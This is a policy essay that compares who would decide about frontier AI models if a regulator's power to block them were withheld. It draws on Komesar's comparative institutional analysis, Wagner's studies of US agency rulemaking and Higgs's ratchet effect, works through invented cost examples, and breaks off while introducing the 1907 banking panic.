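# Who Holds Power If AI Safety Powers Are Withheld: Comparing the Real Alternatives

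## The argument for withholding AI safety powers and the question it leaves open

AI safety powers are legal powers that let a public authority direct AI developers on safety grounds, for instance by making them publish test results or by keeping a dangerous model off the market. Whether the United States should create strong ones was disputed in 2026. Some opponents worry about cost or about falling behind China. Others argue that a regulator strong enough to stop a dangerous AI system is also strong enough to abuse its power, and that the legislature should therefore withhold that power from public regulators altogether.

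The worry is old and deserves a proper answer, but if a power is withheld, somebody still decides whether to train, deploy or sell a given model. To judge the objection, one has to know who that would be and whether they would be any safer than the regulator. The legal scholar Neil Komesar developed a general method for such questions, comparative institutional analysis, which means choosing among institutions by how each would work in practice, faults included.

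### Models, weights and computing power

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from rules that programmers wrote. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes information. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, so developers guard the weights. A frontier model is among the most capable yet built, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models.

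Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power. Lawmakers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs, and set the threshold for a frontier model at around 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The expense keeps the number of frontier developers small. A developer can also use a model internally, for example to help build the next one, so a rule that covers only public release leaves out some of the ways a model can benefit its owner.

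### A ladder of safety powers

Safety powers differ in how much they take out of the developer's hands.

| Safety power | What the regulator can do | What the developer still settles alone |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Require safety plans, test results and incident reports | Everything about the model itself |
| Testing | Test the model, or license a third party to test it | What to do about the results |
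| Inspection | Place evaluators inside the company, with access close to an employee's | What to do about their findings |
| Blocking release | Forbid the developer to sell a model or use it internally | Whether to build it |
| Halting training | Forbid or stop the training run | Which models to propose |

Disclosure, testing and inspection change what outsiders know, while blocking and halting change who has the final say. The final say is the practical ability to settle a decision, regardless of who has the legal authority to do so, and the person, organisation or state that has it is its holder. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that mandatory tests would constrain companies, and complains that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote one safety document to satisfy California's law while keeping another for real use. If companies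 respond this way, a regulator can have several of these powers in law but settle very few decisions in practice.

According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic had mostly backed transparency bills, in California, New York and Illinois. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that this was no longer enough, citing the upheaval that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had caused in cybersecurity. He now wanted mandatory third-party tests and an agency that could block or withdraw models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration requires aircraft to pass inspection. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios judged that his ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

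Some American states had already adopted the most basic AI safety power, required disclosure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarizes the June framework, cites California and New York laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks and assessments of their models. The effect of these laws depends heavily on how officials apply them, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in applying them will matter around the world. The discussion of regulators and courts covers the European Union's powers, which are a separate case.

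In early December 2026, no federal statute appears to have let an agency block a frontier model on safety grounds. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported on 2 December that Amodei was still asking Congress for mandatory tests and a power to block. There was instead a voluntary agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which several leading companies agreed to police themselves, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

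### The power to block, as Amodei proposed it

The running example from here on is the power to block a frontier model's release or internal use. Amodei (2026) gave the most detailed recent defence of this power on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a possible law for frontier AI. He called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argued for slowing down instead. Under the law's five principles, companies would have to assess risks, submit their models to tests and audits, admit embedded evaluators, observe a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and raise capability only as fast as safety keeps up, which Amodei calls pacing the frontier.

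Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model earlier than they do now, before training it or using it internally as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that lists the proposals in detail, adds that companies would share key sensitive material with evaluators or regulators but would not necessarily have to publish it.

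The running example falls under the second principle. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models for biological and cybersecurity dangers, loss of control and other threats to national security. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its commercial release, its training or its use inside the company.

At the inspection level, embedded evaluators would work in every frontier company with access like an employee's, an arrangement modelled on bank supervision. They could be government staff or come from licensed private organisations.

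The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. In its full form, this process involves no humans. Amodei wants a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve its future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

The fifth principle, pacing the frontier, goes further than the second. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds with safety requirements for each, then block the training or deployment of any model that crossed a threshold without meeting the matching requirements. The agency would not have to show that the model was an imminent danger. Amodei suggests CAISSI, the AI safety body at the US standards institute NIST, for this role, and prefers this arrangement to a cap on computing power.

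The proposal has limits. The law would apply only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A decision to block for unacceptable risk would have to go through "a defined administrative process", in Hot Air's wording, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) also mentions a clear procedure. Safety and security work would probably be exempt from the waiting period. Federal rules would set a minimum that states could exceed, and a company that complied with them would still be liable in court for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care.

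Most of these provisions restrain companies or define which companies the law covers. Two of them, the standard of unacceptable risk and the procedure, would hinder an official who wanted to misuse the veto. How much the procedure would hinder that official depends on who writes it, whether the agency must publish its reasons, and whether a court can overturn a refusal. The fifth principle loosens the standard because the agency would set its own thresholds for blocking, and Diario TI notes that Amodei proposes no values for them.

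The waiting period gives some idea of how much leverage officials would have. American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If one company led its nearest rival by four months, a 90-day wait for the leader alone would use up about three quarters of that lead, while a wait for every company would leave their order roughly unchanged. An official who wanted to favour a company would therefore look to extensions and exemptions, which are discretionary.

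### Who aligns the officials?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, criticized this weakness directly. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his argument that the regulator is the plan's single point of failure. He says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI, which means getting it to act as people intend, but writes nothing about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. Le Pogam also argues that rules aimed only at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut out competitors. He calls the result "Skynet with a press office", after the machine that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

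He overstates the case slightly, because a required procedure does restrain officials. But it is far from a design for keeping them honest, so the complaint is still partly right.

Le Pogam raises two opposite fears: that officials will use the veto against companies for their own ends, and that companies will capture the regulator that is supposed to control them. Hot Air argues the second, claiming that Anthropic and its circle built or funded the only organisations able to do the evaluations, so a legal duty to accept evaluators would put Anthropic's associates in charge of its rivals. The piece mixes this charge with gossip about private lives. Gossip aside, the practical difficulty is that people who understand frontier models well enough to inspect them tend to have worked with the companies that make them.

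Hot Air also carries the complaint that the law would extend well below the frontier. Sample legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress reportedly sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, about a hundredth of the compute used for current frontier models. Anthropic's June framework used the same figure, but The Decoder reports that it covered only companies that also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The complaint is a good one if the sample legislation drops this second condition, which few startups would meet.

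In August 2026, three months before Le Pogam's criticism, the technology investor Gavin Baker argued for distributing AI widely, and Amodei called the choice a false one. Baker's position has an advantage over a bare warning about regulators because he at least suggests who else might hold the power, namely a great many people at once. But he leaves open what they would hold. A company can sell millions of customers access to a model and still make every decision about its training and release. Publishing the weights would hand over more, though whether that really disperses power is a question for the discussion of open models. Amodei's reply implies that another option exists, so he should explain who would have the final say under it.

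### The argument in premises

Applied to the running example, the case for withholding runs roughly as follows.

1. A regulator that can block a frontier model's release or internal use has leverage over the companies that build the most capable AI.
2. Officials, or companies that have captured the regulator, could use that leverage to gain or keep power that others cannot check or reverse.
3. Legal limits on the regulator can reduce this danger but cannot remove it.
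4. A legislature should not grant a power that carries such a danger.
5. Therefore the legislature should withhold the power to block.

From here on, "concentration risk" means the danger in premise 2, that a holder uses the final say to gain or keep power that others cannot check or reverse. The first three premises are plausible, and defenders of regulation gain little by disputing them. But premise 4, read strictly, rules out every holder, because a frontier developer that alone decides what to do with its most capable model also carries some concentration risk. Rejecting the regulator for falling short of an ideal that nobody else meets either is what economists call the nirvana fallacy. The conclusion follows only if we add the premise that whoever decides instead carries less concentration risk than the regulator would, which opponents of the power seldom state.

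Let *G* be the total concentration risk if the legislature grants the power, and *W* the total if it withholds it. Premises 1 to 3 establish that *G* is greater than zero. The conclusion needs *G* to be greater than *W*, but none of the premises is about *W*.

A regulator with the power to block models has a veto, but the developer still chooses what to build. A model goes ahead only if the developer wants it to and the regulator does not object. The comparison is therefore between a developer acting alone and a developer subject to a veto, and *G* has to include whatever power the developer keeps.

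Withholding AI safety powers leaves private companies with the final say over halting training, the top rung of the ladder. Anthropic, for example, moved the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and will delay further if its safety work has not progressed enough by then. The delay may well be sincere and wise, but the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside the company can check the original date or the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work counts as ready.

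Opponents of the power also imply different substitutes for a regulator. Freedom Bunker reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told AI companies to police themselves without anyone's permission, which makes each developer the holder of that power. Baker's position implies a far larger and looser group. An argument that one of these would be safer than a regulator does not show that the other would be.

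The missing premise may be true. Frontier developers compete with one another, and a customer who distrusts one can switch to another. A national government has no rival on its own territory and commands police and an army, so a veto over AI would add to power that no company has. However, a company does not have to give the public a hearing or publish its reasons, and it can drop a voluntary commitment that becomes expensive. Which consideration matters more depends on the particular government, the companies and the form of the veto, and an opponent of the veto has to show that the considerations favor withholding it.

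The same demand applies to its supporters. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". That is a reason to think *W* is above zero, but concluding that the regulator should have the veto also requires the comparison.

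## Komesar's method for comparing flawed institutions

Long before AI, economists often neglected the same comparison between flawed institutions. They showed where markets fail, for instance when a factory's smoke harms neighbours who have no part in its sales, and often took the failure as reason enough for the government to step in. In 1964 the economist Ronald Coase objected that governments fail as well. Cole's *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* quotes his remark that "we are choosing between social arrangements which are all more or less failures". Coase accepted that thinking about an optimal system might suggest improvements, but he believed it mostly distracted economists from asking how the available arrangements would work in practice.

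The nirvana fallacy takes its name from Harold Demsetz, who condemned the "nirvana approach" in 1969. Cole points out that Demsetz had committed the fallacy himself two years earlier, in a famous article on why societies adopt private property. Demsetz argued that private ownership is better because people who hunt on common land find it too costly to agree on limits, but he never estimated what it would cost to convert the land to private ownership. Cole accepts that private property may still be the better arrangement.

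Komesar (1996) turned Coase's warning into a method for analysing law and public policy in *Imperfect Alternatives*, first published in 1994. He argued that scholars concentrate on choosing the right social goal and neglect the choice of who should pursue it. For example, two people can agree that nobody should release a dangerous AI model and still disagree about who should decide which models are dangerous. Komesar's candidates are the market, the political process and the courts, which are all large, complex and imperfect.

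### Epstein and the takings case

Komesar accuses many scholars of single institutional analysis. They show that one institution works badly, then recommend giving its decisions to another without examining how the second would work. Cole illustrates the charge with Komesar's criticism of the legal scholar Richard Epstein.

Their dispute concerns the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. A government that takes a house to build a road clearly owes the owner money. But a rule can also lower a property's value while the owner keeps it, as when a zoning law forbids building on a plot. Lawyers call this a regulatory taking if it goes far enough to require compensation. Epstein wants courts to order compensation in many more cases, to protect owners from majorities that impose costs on them.

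Komesar replied that Epstein had misread the danger. In his view, most such rules come from small interest groups that profit from them, and because taxpayers pay the compensation, it does not discourage these groups. Suppose a hotel chain would gain $10 million from a rule that costs its neighbours $15 million. If the neighbours are fully compensated, they stop objecting, three million taxpayers lose $5 each without noticing, and the chain has good reason to ask for another such rule.

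Epstein had also overlooked that his definition would produce far more claims than the courts could hear. Komesar thought that expanding the judiciary enough to hear them all would change its basic character and might turn politicians against it. He concluded that even most property owners could be better off with a flawed legislature than with courts under that much strain.

Cole agrees, and warns that under single institutional analysis, a market failure leads to a government remedy, and when that remedy fails, people call for the market again.

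Edward Rubin used history to reach a similar view of takings. In an article summarized in Wisconsin Law Review's *Volume 2013, No. 2* (2013), he argues that property is a tool for creating markets rather than a natural right, so the government owes no compensation when general legislation takes property from a group with access to the political process. Komesar's model of participation is an attempt to predict which groups have that access.

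### Stakes, costs and the two biases

Participation is any effort to influence a decision, whether by buying, voting, lobbying or suing. Wagner's *The Participation-Centered Model Meets Administrative Process* sets out the variables Komesar uses to predict participation.

The analyst first lists the groups that a decision affects and estimates the stakes for each, meaning what an average member would gain or lose. If a harm will strike only a few people and nobody knows which, the average stake is low because the expected loss is spread over everyone at risk. People act on the stakes they perceive, so if few people understand a danger, few will act on it.

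The distribution of the stakes matters as much as their total. A stake of $1 billion could be divided among ten companies with $100 million each or a hundred million people with $10 each. The companies will hire lawyers, while most of the people will never hear of the decision.

In Komesar's method, people take part in a decision when their stake in it exceeds the sum of three costs. Information costs cover learning that a decision is coming and working out its effects. Organising costs cover finding others with the same interest and getting them to share the expense, though each would prefer to let the rest pay. Access costs cover whatever it takes to be heard, such as paying filing fees or hiring a lobbyist.

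Komesar distinguishes two kinds of bias. Minoritarian bias favours a small group whose members each have a lot at stake, at the expense of a larger group. In *Comparative Institutional Analysis and a New Legal Realism*, Shaffer gives the example of interest groups that draft statutes for legislators to sponsor. Majoritarian bias favours a large group at the expense of a smaller one that stands to lose more. Shaffer's example is American security policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the majority had good reason to want more security and minorities bore the harshest effects.

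A large group with small average stakes sometimes speaks up, because it may contain a subgroup whose members have much more at stake and fight for a result that benefits the whole group. Komesar calls these catalytic subgroups. Environmental organisations do this for people who breathe polluted air.

### An invented rule and the people it affects

As an example with invented figures, suppose the government considers a safety rule for frontier AI. The rule would cost each of five developers $400 million and be worth $50 to each of a hundred million people. It would also save 200 hospitals $1 million each, because faulty AI systems would disrupt their work less often.

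| Group | Members | Stake per member | Total stake | Cost of taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 5 | Lose $400 million | Lose $2 billion | $5 million each |
| General public | 100 million | Gain $50 | Gain $5 billion | $100 each |
| Hospitals | 200 | Gain $1 million | Gain $200 million | $5 million for one joint campaign |

The example first leaves out the hospitals. Only the rule's opponents take part, even though the rule would produce a net gain of $3 billion. Each developer has 80 times as much at stake as it would have to spend, while each member of the public would spend $100 to gain $50. If every member of the public took part, together they would spend $10 billion, twice what the rule is worth to them.

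The imbalance is even greater when we consider how likely a person's effort is to change the outcome. Spending its $5 million is worthwhile for a developer if doing so raises the chance of defeating the rule by more than 1.25 percentage points, since 1.25% of $400 million is $5 million. A member of the public could not justify the expense even if their effort alone were certain to decide the outcome.

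The hospitals would also gain from the rule. None of them would spend $5 million alone to gain $1 million, but if they share the cost of one campaign, each pays $25,000, or 2.5% of its stake. Some will be tempted to let the others pay. A hospital association that already collects dues can largely overcome this problem and argue for the rule.

The hospitals are still weak advocates for the public. The developers have ten times as much at stake and can afford to outspend them. The hospitals' interests also differ from the public's. Suppose the developers offer to accept a narrower rule that protects only medical systems and costs them $200 million in total. Both sides have reason to agree, because the hospitals get everything they wanted and the developers save $1.8 billion. The public, which has no part in the negotiation, loses its $5 billion.

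In the example, the silent majority would gain from the rule, but it could just as well lose, for instance if the rule delayed a model that would save each person $50. The developers would then be the catalytic subgroup, arguing for their customers as well as themselves. An analyst can't tell from the sums which case she is in, so she has to find out what the public stands to gain or lose before she treats its silence as an argument for regulation.

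### The same people in an agency, a market and a court

In an agency, the developers and the hospital association would meet the officials, while most of the public would stay away. The officials could still give weight to the missing $5 billion, since, as Wagner notes, they often do more than mirror what participants tell them. But most of their information would come from the developers.

An accident could give the public more influence than the developers. If the news covers it for weeks, people learn about the danger without having to research it, and supporting the rule may take no more effort than voting for a candidate who promises it. This can correct a minoritarian bias or create a majoritarian one. Suppose the rule were worth only $10 to each of a hundred million voters, or $1 billion in all. If they were angry, they could still get it passed, even though it would cost the developers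 $2 billion.

In a market without the rule, people could in principle pay for the same precautions. If each person paid $20, that would cover the developers' $2 billion cost and leave each person $30 better off. But arranging the deal would cost each person $100, so nobody makes it. The hospitals can bargain over their own contracts, but they cannot buy the general precautions, which cost ten times their whole stake.

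A court's usefulness depends on how the $50 loss is distributed. If everyone loses $50, nobody sues alone, although a lawyer who expects a share of the damages may sue for the whole group. The $50 might instead be the average loss from a rare disaster, where each person has a one in 20,000 chance of losing $1 million and about 5,000 people do. Before the disaster, these people have no reason to organise because they don't know they will be the victims. Afterwards, each has a million-dollar claim, which is worth taking to court.

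Developers that expected to pay those claims would have reason to take the precautions without any rule, because $2 billion of prevention costs less than $5 billion in damages. That incentive weakens if a developer could not pay, and it disappears if fewer than two in five victims can prove their case, since expected damages then fall below the cost of prevention. Still, the court may do better than the agency for the same people in this case. Wagner likewise suggests that tort law, under which victims sue for harm, may sometimes work better than environmental regulation.

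Cole credits Komesar with the observation that institutions tend to "fail together", often at the same time and for the same reasons, though not to the same extent. In the example, if the $5 billion is spread over 200 million people, each has only $25 at stake, which makes it harder to organise voters, customers or plaintiffs. Complexity has a similar effect. If few outsiders understand how a model fails, commenters cannot answer the developers' technical claims, customers cannot tell which product is safer, and victims struggle to prove what caused their loss.

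Frontier AI affects a great many people and is hard to understand, so this claim weakens a common argument against regulators. A critic who shows that officials would struggle to understand it must also show that they would struggle more than whoever would decide instead, since judges and customers face the same difficulty. Developers know their own models best, but understanding the danger does not give them the public's stake in avoiding it.

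### What Wagner found in US agencies

Wagner studies how American agencies make rules. An agency publishes a proposal, accepts comments from anyone, considers them, and then faces lawsuits from people who dislike the result. Most of the documents are free and filing a comment costs nothing, so participation looks cheap.

Wagner argues that commenting on proposed rules takes a lot of time. A skilled employee of a public interest group needs dozens of hours to comment on a typical proposal of more than forty pages, and about twice as long if she also reads the background material. The Environmental Protection Agency alone issued over 300 rules a year in the late 1980s.

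The courts have made matters worse while trying to make the process fair. Judges will hear an objection to a rule only if somebody raised it in the comments, so companies raise every objection they can think of. Agencies answer at enormous length because they fear losing in court. Judges may also make an agency start over if its final rule differs too much from its proposal, so agencies have a reason to settle the contents with whoever is most likely to sue before publishing anything.

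Wagner and her colleagues studied air pollution rules and found that, before publication, the agency averaged 140 contacts per rule with the companies it regulated and fewer than one with public interest groups. Across several studies that Wagner collected, these groups also filed no comments on about half of the rules intended to benefit the public.

These figures come from environmental and similar rules of past decades, and a count of contacts does not measure influence. Wagner says one can't tell from the figures how the content of the rules changed, but she cites a 2006 study by Jason and Susan Webb Yackee that found a "bias towards business" in both the comments and the changes agencies made. She suspects that public interest groups kept up better in the 1970s, but admits that her evidence is anecdotal.

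In *The Administrative Process from the Bottom Up*, Komesar and Wagner argue that giving poorer groups money would not solve the problem, because participants with high stakes can keep raising the costs for everyone else. They also do not assume that judges would correct the agency's bias. Companies can use lawsuits to delay rules, which helps only those who think there is too much regulation. Komesar and Wagner conclude that judicial review of agencies needs to be reformed or abolished. One reform they discuss is a public advocate, in effect a catalytic subgroup deliberately created by law.

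The power to block a frontier model is closer to another of Wagner's examples, the licensing of pesticides. Officials judge a pesticide largely on the manufacturer's own studies. The public may not see the toxicity studies until the decision is final. Even then, a citizen has to visit an office in Washington and sign certification papers, and the law requires the agency to give her name and address to the manufacturer.

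A regulator that judged AI models on confidential test results would probably hear most from each model's developer, and perhaps from rivals who wanted the model rejected. This supports the fear that companies will capture the regulator, but gives much less reason to fear that officials will seek power for themselves.

Wagner's evidence does not yet favour withholding the power either, because it covers the faults of only one institution. She leaves the comparison with other institutions as a next step.

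### Rival meanings of "institution"

An opponent of the veto who says that the market should decide might mean either competition among many companies or the judgment of one company's executives. The word "institution" is similarly ambiguous, and Cole collects more than a dozen definitions of it. Komesar uses it to mean a large process by which society makes decisions, such as a market or a court system. The economist Douglass North used it to mean the rules of the game, and he called the bodies that play by them organisations.

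Cole argues that scholars can define "institution" in whatever way suits their question, as long as they say which definition they are using. Elinor Ostrom wanted to know why some communities succeed in managing shared resources such as fisheries and others fail, so she studied the rules people actually followed. Komesar wanted to know who should decide a legal question, so he compared decision-makers.

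Scholars also disagree about what makes one arrangement better than another. Cole judges arrangements by their net effect on social welfare, including the costs of making and enforcing agreements. Others look first at how the poorest fare. Komesar focuses on participation and leaves the choice of social goal open.

Both meanings of "institution" are useful for the power to block. An organisation or a person holds the final say, so Komesar's question about who decides comes first. But an agency that must publish its reasons and answer to a court is a different alternative from the same agency without those duties. Coase had such cases in mind when he wrote that the choices that usually arise are whether to change an agency's structure or amend a provision in a statute.

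### Shaffer's objection and the replies

Shaffer admires Komesar's method and has used it for years, but calls it "empty" unless someone studies how real institutions work in particular settings. In the case of the invented rule, for example, the agency looks bad because the public's cost of taking part is $100. If the cost were $10, the public would have good reason to take part, and the model provides no way to determine the right figure.

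Shaffer began his own research assuming that the World Trade Organization favoured trade too much over the environment. One test case was an American ban on shrimp from Asian countries that did not require nets that let sea turtles escape. In Thailand he found luxury hotels destroying the turtles' nesting sites, villagers so poor that they had reason to steal the eggs, and shrimp farmers ruined by the sudden ban. These findings made him much more cautious about telling trade judges how to read the rules.

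Shaffer makes other criticisms. Komesar explains behaviour by costs and benefits, which leaves out the habits and shared assumptions of the people who work in an institution. His three broad categories leave little room for agencies or for private bodies that make rules. The comparison is static, although legislatures and courts may respond to each other. The two biases can also be hard to tell apart. Economists usually blame tariffs on small groups of producers, but free trade can also benefit a majority while severely harming a few workers.

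Several of these gaps can be filled. Shaffer thinks an analyst can study an institution's habits alongside its incentives, and Komesar and Wagner have since extended the model to agencies. The ambiguity of the biases is harder to remove. Participation and institutions also shape each other, so it is often unclear which is the cause. Shaffer therefore calls the method a framework for organising evidence rather than a testable theory.

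The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule agrees that the choice between institutions depends on facts, but believes that courts can rarely establish them. He concludes that judges should follow a simple rule in every case: keep to the text of a statute and, where it is unclear, leave the interpretation to agencies or the legislature. Shaffer objects that this makes one institutional choice regardless of context.

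Vermeule's argument deserves serious weight in AI policy, where the evidence is thin and the decision cannot wait. But it does not justify withholding safety powers. A fixed rule for deciding under ignorance also needs a justification, and "withhold the power when in doubt" is justified only if the developers' mistakes and abuses would usually be easier to bear than the regulator's. Judging whether they would be still requires Komesar's comparison of institutions.

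When someone does supply the facts, the method can produce varied answers. In the Wisconsin Law Review symposium, Peter Swire applies it to information policy. He judges that national rules for medical privacy were worth having despite their faults, and that $19 billion in public incentives spurred the adoption of electronic health records. He thinks self-regulation of internet privacy was quite possibly right in the late 1990s but had become worse than legislation by 2013. In cybersecurity he sees market failures but doubts that a law would help. These are one scholar's judgments, but he did not start with a favourite institution.

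### Two changes for the power to block

Komesar includes firms in the market. Cole observes that Komesar treats corporations mainly as participants in decisions, while admitting that they could also be treated as institutions. The analyst has to treat a frontier AI developer as an institution, because withholding the power to block leaves the final say with the developer. Komesar asks who can influence a legislature's decisions and how hard it is for them to do so, and the analyst should ask the same about the developer. A large investor with a seat on the board can influence it easily. An employee can object, perhaps at the risk of her job. Most of the hundred million people in the example can at most stop buying the developer's product, and they may not be customers in the first place.

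The developer spends $5 million on lobbying to protect $400 million if the regulator has a veto, but has no need to lobby if there is no veto, because it makes the decision itself. An analyst who counts only lobbying will therefore see heavy corporate influence over the regulator and none over the alternative.

The other change is to compare institutions by concentration risk, which is what worries those who would withhold the veto. Komesar instead asks which institution makes better decisions, meaning decisions that take into account the interests of everyone affected. A regulator that wrongly blocks a model has made a bad decision, but it gains little lasting power if a court can overturn that decision next month. A developer might make excellent safety decisions for years while gaining a position that nobody could challenge. Komesar's method allows this change because he leaves the goal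 open, but he does not provide the measures needed to compare the danger across such different holders of power.

Komesar's model of officials also needs adjusting. Komesar and Wagner assume that officials and judges react to the people who take part. They treat the motives of officials and judges as secondary, because good motives can produce bad results and vice versa. They admit this assumption is "reductive". It is a reasonable way to study why industry dominates rulemaking, but an official who wants to stay in power, or an executive who wants to escape all control, has his own stake and may act on it whatever the participants want.

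Participation still matters, because it helps predict who would notice such an attempt and resist it. The public's interest in preventing concentrated power resembles the $50 gain in the example. It is enormous in total, but each person's share is small and seems worth less than the effort of defending it. A rival company or an opposition party may have enough at stake to resist on everyone's behalf. Without such a group, there is little reason under Komesar's model to expect resistance, whether a regulator or a developer holds the power.

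## How to find out who would decide instead

A legislature that withholds a power from a regulator rarely names anyone else to hold it. Komesar's comparison requires specific alternatives, so the first step is to identify who would make the decision if the regulator could not.

### Tracing a decision

1. Name the exact decision.
2. Ask whether someone must still make it if the regulator cannot.
3. List everyone who has the physical, financial or legal means to settle it.
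4. Ask who could overrule each of them, and how quickly.

Finding out who would decide requires a question about a specific decision, such as whether a company may start selling a particular model next month. "Who should control AI?" is too vague to trace to particular people. Small differences in wording can also change the answer. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei wanted the release of unsafe models to be "blocked or reversed". Blocking a release and reversing it are separate decisions. A developer can block its own release by keeping the model on its servers, and reverse one by switching off customers' access. But if it has published the weights, other people have copies and nobody can reverse the release.

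The second step is easy to skip. The newsletter mtslive, writing about the dispute between Baker and Amodei, says that without regulation "the same decisions are being made" by each AI company for itself. This is true of releases, since someone has to decide whether to sell a finished model, but not of everything in Amodei's proposal. If Congress never creates his waiting period, nobody has the power to grant extensions or exemptions from it. Opponents of regulation are right that a regulator can create new power as well as take over existing power.

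Someone has physical means if they control the thing itself, such as the servers that hold a model's weights. They have financial means if they can cut off money or supplies the developer cannot do without, and legal means if courts or police will enforce their orders. The list of people who might decide should include those with no official role in the decision.

The last step ends when the analyst reaches someone whom nobody can overrule in time. For example, a court that takes two years to reverse a release does not have the final say over a model that will be obsolete in one year. The analyst has to do the whole exercise twice, once with the power granted and once with it withheld.

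### Three results of withholding

When a legislature withholds a power, someone else may make the decision, or nobody may. The decision may also wait until a crisis, when a frightened legislature grants the power in a hurry.

If a law is withheld, nobody makes the decisions that only that law would have created, such as the one about exemptions. Nobody decides an outcome, either, when it depends on so many people that none of them can settle it. In a city with a hundred bakeries, no baker decides the price of bread, and one who doubles her price loses most of her customers. People who want to withhold AI safety powers usually hope that power will be spread out in a similar way. The test is whether one person could change the outcome by changing her mind. The head of a frontier developer can, at least for that developer's model.

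A decision can also pass to someone else first and cause a crisis later. mtslive argues that companies left to regulate themselves must guess how the public and the state would react if they failed, which could make them more or less cautious than a law would. The threat of a later crackdown is therefore some restraint, but only on executives who think a crackdown is likely and expect to be around when it comes.

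### Higgs's ratchet

*Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs's history of the growth of American government, gives the best-known account of powers granted in a crisis. In a war or a depression, he argues, the public demands action and the government takes on powers that it could not have gained in calm times. When the emergency ends, it gives up some of them and keeps the rest. Officials and the businesses that profit from the new agencies defend them, and voters get used to them. The government therefore starts the next crisis with more power than it had before the last one. Higgs calls this the ratchet effect, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way.

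Federal spending during and after the First World War fits the pattern. It rose from about $0.7 billion in 1916 to $18.5 billion in 1919, then fell to $2.9 billion by 1927. Prices had risen by about 60% since 1916, so real spending was still around two and a half times its 1916 level. Part of the increase came from paying for the war, since interest on the national debt made up about a quarter of the 1927 total.

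The legal evidence is more relevant to AI. In 1917 Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let the president control dealings in gold and foreign currency during the war. In March 1933, more than fourteen years after the fighting stopped, Franklin Roosevelt cited it as his authority to close every bank in the country. Three days later, Congress approved the closure.

Some evidence also counts against the ratchet, or at least against making it the main explanation. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and ended up with a larger government, relative to its economy, than the United States. Congress abolished the agency, created in the 1930s, that set American air fares. Abigail Hall and Ryan Yonk, introducing a 2025 symposium on Higgs's idea, note that federal employment grew from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million in 2024, but the population more than doubled, so there were fewer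 federal employees per person. Crises clearly help governments gain power, and some of that power lasts, but how much varies a great deal.

Higgs distrusted big government, and people who share his distrust often cite him, but his argument is a problem for anyone who wants to withhold a safety power. If a crisis is likely, withholding the power may only delay the grant until legislators are least able to limit it. The alternative is a bounded grant, a safety power with limits such as a narrow purpose, published reasons, court review and an expiry date.

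The earlier comparison of *G* and *W*, the concentration risks of granting and withholding, can include this possibility. Let *q* be the chance of a crisis that makes Congress act. If Congress withholds the power now, the risk is *w* without a crisis and *h* after a hasty grant. If it makes a bounded grant now, the risk is *g* without a crisis and *k* after a crisis in which Congress expands the grant. Then:

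*W* = (1 − *q*)*w* + *qh*

*G* = (1 − *q*)*g* + *qk*

In an invented example, *q* is 40%, *w* is 10, *g* is 12 and *h* is 40. If the limits in the bounded grant partly survive the crisis and *k* is 25, then *W* is 22 and *G* is 17.2, so granting the power now is safer even though it is slightly riskier in calm times. If the limits collapse and *k* is also 40, *G* rises to 23.2 and withholding is safer. This calculation leaves out the chance that a competent regulator would make the crisis less likely.

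The ratchet argument favours an early grant only if early limits hold under pressure. Higgs's evidence is mixed. The bank closures of 1933 suggest that a president in a hurry will stretch whatever statute is available, which is a reason not to leave one on the books. One has to look at cases to judge how bad a hasty grant would be and who decides until it comes.

### J. P. Morgan in 1907

In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Second Bank of the United States, warning against power in the hands of "a few men irresponsible to the people". The old charter ran out in 1836, and the country had no central bank until 1913.

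In October 1907 some speculators tried and failed to corner the shares of a copper company, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money from banks and trust companies connected with the speculators. (Trust companies took deposits much as banks did, but kept less cash.) A sound institution could survive such a run if somebody lent it money until its depositors calmed down. The decision to trace is which institutions would get these loans. It could not wait, because an institution that got no loan would close within days or hours.

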